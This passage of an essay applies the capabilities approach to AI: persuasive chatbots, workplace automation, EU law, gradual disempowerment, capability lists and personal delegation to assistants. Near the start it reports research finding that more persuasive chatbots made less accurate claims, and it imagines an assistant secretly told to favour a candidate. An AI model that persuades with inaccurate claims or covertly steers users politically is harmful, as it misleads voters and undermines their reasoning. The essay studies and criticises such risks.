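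In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 19 models and almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

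Changing someone's mind does not in itself reduce her freedom. A voter who learns something true about a candidate and changes her vote has used her practical reason well. But if the chatbot gave her a false statistic, she has reasoned from a claim she would reject if she knew better. The studies' findings on accuracy are therefore more worrying than their findings on the size of the shifts.

The experiments probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot. A party would first have to persuade uninterested or hostile voters to talk to its chatbot. A company whose assistant people already consult every day would not have this problem. If the company instructed its assistant to favour one candidate, users might never find out, so voters would be safer with several independent assistants and public rules about political instructions.

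### Working with AI and under it

The material side of control over one's environment raises a similar issue, because employers usually decide how AI is introduced at work. British debates about automation mostly concern how many jobs will disappear. In *AI as threat or friend to workers?*, a post based on her research in law and philosophy, Siapka (2026) argues that this emphasis can itself harm workers. Workers who believe that machines will inevitably replace them are more likely to accept lower pay and worse conditions, and may stop trying to influence how their employers use AI.

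Siapka uses the capabilities approach to judge automation by whether it gives workers more freedom, not only by whether it raises output. Having a job is not enough either, since Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes being able to do work that uses practical reason and involves mutual recognition. Siapka therefore welcomes AI that takes over dangerous or dehumanising tasks, and opposes AI that manages people in ways that make their work more gruelling.

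She also stresses leisure, which gives people time for politics and community life as well as rest. If software lets a clerk finish five days' work in four, her employer could expand her opportunities by giving her the fifth day off at full pay. If he fills that day with new cases instead, the firm's output rises by a quarter but she gains no leisure. Siapka suggests that governments could use the wealth AI creates to fund a four-day week or a basic income, so that people could refuse work that does not expand their capabilities.

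Some workers have already benefited from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved most, while the most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often, which matters for recognition at work but would not show up in a measure of productivity.

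AI can also help people get hired. *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,000 job applicants, who were interviewed by either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made the final decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers, and 78% of those given a choice of interviewer picked the AI. This is encouraging for someone like Nadia, but the AI in this experiment gathered information for people to judge. The results do not show that she would do as well if software ranked her and nobody checked the ranking.

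Young people may have more trouble finding a first job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, finds in American payroll records that after generative AI became widespread in late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The study can't rule out every other cause. Missing out on a first job would be a serious harm, because people often acquire at work the skills and contacts that lead to the next job.

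The OECD's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries and found that most firms in the United States and Europe used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. Managers often thought the software improved their decisions, but some worried that nobody was clearly accountable for mistakes, that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic, or that it didn't adequately protect workers' health. If a manager can't explain why the software cut someone's shifts, the worker can't reason with the manager about the decision.

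Siapka is right that none of this is inevitable, but fear is only part of the reason workers accept poor terms. If software can do the clerk's job for less, the clerk is in a weak bargaining position even if she is optimistic about AI. Siapka says she offers a roadmap rather than clear-cut answers, and its largest gap is that it doesn't explain why firms that could keep the gains from automation would share them.

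### What European law requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who get work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, some say in how they are managed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor or make decisions about them, and may not use those systems to process data about their emotional state or private conversations. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review.

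The Dutch parents lacked rights like these. A rider whose account closes overnight loses her income at once. If she is given a reason and a person to contact, she may be able to get a mistake corrected before she misses her rent. But a review protects her only if the reviewer can see what the software did and has the power to reverse it. The directive also does not cover ordinary warehouse employees whose employers use similar software.

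Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classes as high-risk many systems that rank job applicants, allocate tasks, monitor performance or help decide on promotion and dismissal, as well as systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them and must assign competent people to oversee it. The duties for high-risk systems take effect later than the bans, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

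Both laws mainly protect people from particular systems and decisions. They do less for workers whose employers treat them lawfully but no longer need them.

### Losing influence without a culprit

People who are no longer needed may also lose political influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could eventually happen to almost everyone, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument goes as follows:

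1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
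5. Losses in one area spread to others, as when a company uses its wealth to win favourable laws and becomes richer still.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

Nobody in this account has to do anything obviously wrong. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision may lose customers to a faster competitor, so its managers drop the requirement. A government that automates its offices because the service is cheaper and often better also comes to depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Soldiers and police can also check a government's power by refusing to fire on a crowd, and automated weapons would weaken that check.

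Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little influence over where the economy and government are heading. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Proponents of the capabilities approach can object to both, because a high income can't make up for losing political control.

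One reason to doubt the argument is that earlier machines also replaced workers, and most people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all tasks. That answer depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while firms still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power.

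A second doubt is that people would notice the change and vote to stop it, perhaps by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because citizens who live on state payments depend on the state to keep paying. Siapka expects a secure income to give people more time for politics, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Both could be right, in which case a basic income would be safest if voters secured it while the economy still needed their work and made it hard to repeal.

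Third, people's rights don't depend only on their usefulness. In many countries, pensioners and people with severe disabilities have kept and even extended their rights despite having little economic power. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy, although its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry. These examples show that good institutions can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But in each case most other citizens still worked, paid taxes and staffed the government, so the examples are weaker evidence about a society where hardly anyone does.

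Nussbaum's theory explains why someone who produces nothing still has a full claim to all ten capabilities, which a theory that based rights on people's contributions could not do. However, she says little about what would make a government honour that claim, beyond protections such as constitutions and courts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the need for human labour has been another such protection, so a society that automates its labour would need a new protection in its place.

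The argument also implies that checking people's capabilities one at a time can miss a loss of collective control. Suppose a town of 10,000 voters settles 100 public matters a year through its elected council. Over ten years, the council hands 90 of these matters to automated systems and can't realistically take them back. Each voter still has one of 10,000 equal votes and the same rights of speech and assembly, but those votes now govern only a tenth as many matters.

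Nussbaum can condemn this because she requires effective participation, not just the right to vote. Applying that standard means measuring what voters control together as well as what each is allowed to do. Each individual still has a claim to a share in that collective power, but the power exists only if enough people have it. Similarly, the right to strike is worth little to one worker if the employer can run the factory without any workers.

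If a council hands over one matter in a hundred at a time, each handover may look acceptable to auditors who compare it only with the situation just before. They would do better to compare the present with a fixed earlier year, which would show the total loss. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would suit this comparison, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation.

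Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI, improving democratic procedures, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. Danaher's doubts about AI assistants apply to the delegates too, because someone who can't tell whether her delegate is serving her has not regained much control. Kulveit and colleagues admit that limits on AI would probably be only stopgaps, because the limits are costly and firms and countries have an incentive to evade them. They think nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

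A town can still keep some of its choices open when it automates decisions. Before automating one, its council could publish how long staff would need to take the work back, and then have them practise doing so once a year.

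## Who decides which freedoms matter and how much is enough

Somebody has to choose which freedoms matter most, just as a council that can't practise taking back every decision it has automated has to choose the most important ones. An auditor who checks a tutoring app against Nussbaum's ten capabilities has accepted her list, and a company that sells the app in fifty countries has to decide how much of each capability is enough. Even if everyone agreed on the list and the amounts, an adult might still want to give up one of these freedoms.

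### Sen's case against a fixed list

In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) does not attach a fixed list of capabilities to his approach because people assess capabilities for many purposes, from measuring poverty to judging human rights. He wants public discussion to select and weigh the relevant ones in each context. For instance, a study of a social media app for teenagers would need to include play, which a study of weather forecasts for farmers could reasonably leave out. Sen also warns against a "fixed and final" list because people's understanding of society progresses.

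Sen also has a democratic reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks philosophers may offer ideas and arguments, but the people concerned are the legitimate source of decisions about which lives they have reason to value.

Discussion rarely produces full agreement, but Sen argues that partial agreement can be enough. Suppose four groups in a district must choose between an AI reading tutor and an AI health line. The tutor would bring two units of literacy and one of health, while the health line would bring one of literacy and two of health. The groups value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. The group that values literacy most scores the tutor at 2 and the health line at 2.5, and the group that values it least scores them at 1.4 and 2.2. All four groups prefer the health line, so they can choose it without agreeing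 on an exact weight. They would no longer all agree if a fifth group joined that valued literacy more than health.

Ingrid Robeyns and Sabina Alkire have each worked out how such a discussion might go. Robeyns asks researchers to publish their list and the method behind it, and to draw up an ideal list before cutting it down to what they can measure. Alkire starts from broad dimensions of life, such as knowledge and sociability, and has a facilitator discuss with local people what they need in each. When she used her method in Pakistan, very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material things. A team designing an AI tool for them might have asked only about income and missed these other values.

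### Why Nussbaum commits herself

Nussbaum thinks that freedom in general is too vague a goal for a theory of justice, because some freedoms limit others. If rich people are free to give large sums to political campaigns, poorer people's votes are worth less. She also thinks that the strength of people's wishes doesn't show which freedoms are central. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little to keep their vote, but she holds that only the vote is a fundamental entitlement.

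At a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. Nussbaum answers that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. She seems right. A landlord who wants software that rejects tenants of one race is asking for a freedom that is unjust in itself, however he uses it.

She also considers letting each nation justify its own list, but objects that many traditional ideas of justice made women second-class citizens, so a nation's own list might repeat that wrong instead of correcting it. She distinguishes justifying a list from implementing it. Philosophers can argue that a list is right for every country, but each country has to adopt it through its own institutions, and other states may use sanctions or force only against grave crimes.

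That separation addresses the charge that she wants to impose her values, but not the suspicion that the list merely reflects them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Susan Moller Okin found it suspicious that the list had stayed basically the same after years of discussion across cultures. The only good reply is to defend each item individually.

Sen's and Nussbaum's positions are closer than their dispute suggests, because public reasoning depends on certain capabilities. A woman who cannot read, or who risks a beating if she goes to the meeting, has no part in choosing the list. Elizabeth Anderson bases a theory of justice on a similar idea, that people are entitled to whatever capabilities they need to function as equal citizens in a democracy. Education and safety from violence are easy to justify on this basis. Play and concern for other species are harder to justify,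 so people who want to protect them need Nussbaum's broader argument or a vote in their favor.

### When a community chooses

*Envisioning Communities* applies Sen's side of the dispute to AI. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) object that the label "AI for social good" is loose enough to cover projects as different as police reform and predictive policing. They propose a method, PACT, in which the communities a project will affect decide what counts as good.

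The designers and their first partners identify everyone the project will affect and try to include at least one member of each group. Together they ask which functionings people want to achieve, which of these matter most to the most vulnerable, and which would help people achieve others. They later check whether the system has expanded the chosen capabilities or damaged any. Participants receive some form of compensation, and the community's representatives can end the project.

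Some of the researchers had helped run workshops in Mumbai on AI and tuberculosis, which identified needs that AI researchers alone would often have missed. This is good evidence for consulting people outside the field. But the participants they list were health officials, non-profit organisations, researchers and other experts, so the workshops do not show what happens when patients choose.

Bondi and colleagues prefer that communities settle matters through moderated discussion rather than a simple vote, because a majority might favour a polluting factory beside a river even though it would ruin life for the people who live there. The aim is to reach decisions everyone can reasonably accept, as in the vTaiwan programme, which uses an online platform to search for shared values. Bondi and colleagues also hold that nobody should lose basic entitlements for the sake of overall welfare.

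This last condition brings back part of what they had rejected, because it works only if some entitlements are settled beforehand, as on Nussbaum's list. If community consensus decided which entitlements were basic, the condition would not protect the families by the river from their neighbours. The method therefore seems most defensible when the community chooses a project's purpose and the list limits what the project may do to anyone. A neighbourhood could then prefer a language app to a job-search tool, but it could not approve a camera system that left one ethnic group afraid to go outdoors.

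### Whether AI calls for a new item

Anyone who proposes a new item for Nussbaum's list has to link it to the existing ones. Access to AI, an obvious candidate, does not fit because AI is a resource and the list consists of freedoms. Even a deaf employee who relies on speech-to-text software needs it to work and to talk with colleagues, and the list already covers both. She could do without the software if something else served her equally well.

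The case for protecting people from what software can infer about them is stronger. The tenth item on Nussbaum's list includes freedom from unwarranted search and seizure, a phrase suited to physical searches by officials. Suppose an employer's system infers from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant. Nobody has searched her home or taken anything, but she may lose a promotion, and if a violent partner finds out, she may be in danger. Other women who hear about it may stop buying what they need for their health. These links to work, bodily integrity and health are the kind of argument Nussbaum asks for, but they support rewording the tenth item more than adding an eleventh.

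The list would need a new capability only if people could have all ten existing ones above their thresholds and still lose something that a life worthy of human dignity requires. Such a loss is hard to find because the existing capabilities are so broad. For example, affiliation already covers the problem of flattering chatbots, and practical reason covers the loss of judgement.

This breadth keeps the list short but leaves much to interpretation. An employer could accept the tenth item and deny that it has anything to do with shopping data. Courts and legislatures would have to settle such disputes, so they would decide much of what the list means for AI. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* makes the related complaint that once people start naming capabilities, it is not obvious where to stop.

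### Whether dignity can select the items

The argument about the pregnant employee relies on the idea of a life worthy of dignity, but critics doubt that this idea can determine which capabilities belong on Nussbaum's list. *Human dignity in the capability approach* (Claassen, 2015) criticises her use of dignity to ground her theory. One reason for doubt is that Nussbaum first based the list on what makes a life "truly human" and only later on what makes it worthy of dignity, yet the items hardly changed, so perhaps neither idea determined what she included.

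Another objection is that the theory is circular. If people have dignity because they can reason about their lives, and dignity requires society to protect practical reason, the premise already contains the conclusion. A milder objection is that although dignity gives us a reason to respect people, we can't use it to identify the capabilities that respect requires.

Appealing to dignity alone can settle some questions about AI but not others. Few people would deny that a government offends against dignity when its software wrongly flags parents as cheats. But if a groom has a chatbot write his wedding speech, one guest may think it beneath the dignity of the occasion and another may see nothing wrong with it.

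In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) bases her list of capabilities on several notions that support one another, not on dignity alone. She also connects dignity with active striving, which people can have without much ability to reason, so her argument for including practical reason on the list need not start from practical reason.

This deals with the circularity better than with the vagueness. Ideas can fit together and still be wrong, so the theory has to be checked against judgements from outside it, such as the judgement that a husband wrongs his wife by forcing her to have sex. People can use such judgements to correct the list when they share them, but the theory can't settle cases where they disagree, such as the wedding speech.

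*Capability without dignity?* (2020) considers whether the capabilities approach needs dignity as its foundation, and whether the idea does the approach more harm than good. Without dignity, the approach would lose a reason to prefer some kinds of care over others. Suppose two care assistants keep an old man equally healthy and content, but one asks him what he wants and the other decides for him. Dignity gives a reason to prefer the first even though his health and satisfaction do not, because Nussbaum takes it to favour policies that support people's agency over those that treat them as passive recipients.

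Claassen uses a narrower criterion. According to Liberal Currents, he builds a theory of justice around one central capability, "navigational agency", which is roughly the ability to move freely between different ways of living. This makes it easier to refuse a demand for free skiing equipment, but it seems to make it harder to explain what society owes someone with a severe cognitive disability, who may never have much navigational agency.

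### Thresholds for a product sold worldwide

Someone who accepts the whole list still has to decide how much of each capability is enough. Nussbaum leaves the exact thresholds to each nation, partly because histories and traditions differ. On a question such as abortion, she thinks people can use her approach to identify what they should consider, but not to settle the answer. Another reason to leave the thresholds to each nation is that the list includes citizens' right to take part in the political choices that govern their lives, and a philosopher who fixed every threshold would leave them with fewer choices to make.

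AI products do not fit this division of labour well. A company that offers one chatbot in many countries decides how quickly the chatbot connects a suicidal user with a person, what it tells women about contraception, and whether a fifteen-year-old may use it as a companion. Where no law covers these choices, they work as thresholds, although the people who make them are unelected. Nussbaum points out that there is no world government, accountable to people as a whole, to specify the capabilities for everyone.

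She leaves open whether thresholds should be the same in every country. Setting lower thresholds in poorer countries seems disrespectful to people who were born there by chance. Equal thresholds would require richer countries to help pay, and might deny nations the right to decide for themselves.

A company faces a small version of this problem. Suppose a round-the-clock team for users in crisis costs €2 million a year in each language. In a language with 20 million users, that is 10 cents per user, but in one with 200,000 it is €10. A company that required each language's users to cover the cost of their own team would probably drop the team for the smaller language. If all the users shared the cost of both teams, each would pay about 20 cents.

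Whether a chatbot should treat groups of people differently depends on the reason for the difference. If Germany's parliament and courts have set stricter limits on speech than the United States has, a chatbot can reasonably follow German law in Germany. A smaller market is a poor reason to give speakers of a small language less help in a crisis, because they have not decided that they need less.

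A nation's discretion to set its own thresholds also has limits. A government exceeds them if it orders a chatbot to refuse all questions about the opposition, because no adequate threshold for political participation would permit this. The company that runs the chatbot must then comply or leave the country, and if it leaves, people may also lose a source of medical information. Under Nussbaum's theory, the order is wrong, but the theory assigns duties mainly to governments, so it offers little guidance on whether the company should comply or leave.

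### An adult who would rather not decide

Suppose Helen is 45, in good health and well informed about AI. She lets an assistant choose her meals, answer her friends' messages and decide which jobs she applies for. She finds this restful and doesn't want to stop.

Nussbaum wants policy to aim at capabilities rather than functionings, so she would leave the choice to Helen. A government that made everyone plan would impose one idea of a good life on people who value obedience or contemplation more.

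Nussbaum reports that Richard Arneson would have government promote healthy functioning itself. Someone could extend this view to judgement, which, like health, is useful for almost anything a person might want to do and may be hard to recover. Leaving Helen alone now could therefore reduce her choices later.

The argument is weaker when extended from health to good judgement. A doctor can measure blood pressure without knowing what a patient believes, but officials promoting good judgement would have to decide which of Helen's decisions were really her own, and they might be tempted to count the ones they agreed with.

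Nussbaum's exceptions for children and for humiliation show when more pressure would be justified. A child has not yet developed her adult abilities, so a school may forbid a twelve-year-old to have an AI assistant write every essay, even if she and her parents would prefer it. Humiliation is an exception because Nussbaum derives her whole list of capabilities from dignity and respect, so a government cannot treat respect as optional. A benefits office could not, for example, offer quicker payments to applicants who let it publish their fraud scores. But this exception covers only how governments treat people, so it would not stop Helen from paying for an app that insults her until she goes running.

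The case becomes harder after three years, when Helen finds that she cannot choose between two flats without the assistant. She never decided to give up that ability, but having opportunities to use it did little to preserve it because she never took them. Almost every ability fades without use, including fitness, friendship and political skill. If the argument for making children practise to develop abilities also allowed government to make adults practise to keep all of theirs, government would control most of adults' time.

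Nussbaum does not claim to have a general answer for choices that destroy capabilities, and she mostly leaves them to politics. She says people can reasonably disagree about selling one's organs, taking hard drugs and playing dangerous sports, and remarks that the usual compromises do not always make sense, since alcohol is legal although it is extremely destructive. She finds reasonable safety rules plausible unless losing the option would make people's lives incompatible with dignity. London and Heidari's conditions for paternalism would not permit anyone to overrule Helen, because there is plenty of time to warn her, but a legislature could regulate what companies sell her.

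### A ban, a default or a way back

A legislature could choose between three kinds of rule.

| Rule | Helen's choice now | Her ability to choose later |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on assistants that make major personal decisions | Lost | Protected from this danger |
| A default under which the assistant asks for her own view first, unless she turns this off | Kept | Protected while she leaves it on |
| A guaranteed way back, under which she may hand over everything but the company must help her to resume | Kept | Recoverable, if she still has enough skill and wants to use it |

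The ban protects the most ability but would be hard to apply. If the assistant may still recommend a job and Helen always accepts, the ban changes very little. A ban could also harm people who need someone else to decide with them. Nussbaum allows a surrogate to supply part of an internal capability that a person with a cognitive disability cannot develop alone, and an assistant might one day help with this.

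A default barely burdens Helen, since she can turn it off in a moment. But the people who most want to stop deciding are the most likely to turn it off, so it is least likely to help them. It would help people who drift into dependence without meaning to, and they may well be the larger group.

To go back to making her own decisions, Helen would need more than a right to cancel. She would need her records in a form she could use, an explanation of the assistant's choices, and some practice at making decisions. When she signed up, the company could offer to return her decisions to her for two weeks every six months. She could accept or refuse while she was still able to judge whether she wanted this. On Claassen's theory, this kind of protection would be central because it preserves her ability to move to another way of living.

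A company can do less about friendships. It can give Helen copies of the messages the assistant sent, but it cannot stop her friends from drifting away. If they have, she needs places where newcomers can meet people, which a council is more likely to provide than a software firm. Judgement is also hard to restore, because someone who has adopted her assistant's opinions may see no reason to want her own back. A friend or doctor can ask her what she thinks and why, but cannot make her care about the answer.

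The most reasonable combination is to require that people can reverse their choice, turn protections on by default, and ban an arrangement only for children or when an adult could not get out of it. Nearly everyone who uses the capabilities approach would prohibit slavery even if the slave had signed a contract. Helen's arrangement is nothing like slavery as long as she can overrule the assistant whenever she likes. A contract that fined her each time she overruled it would be closer to slavery, and a court should refuse to enforce that contract even if she had signed it gladly.
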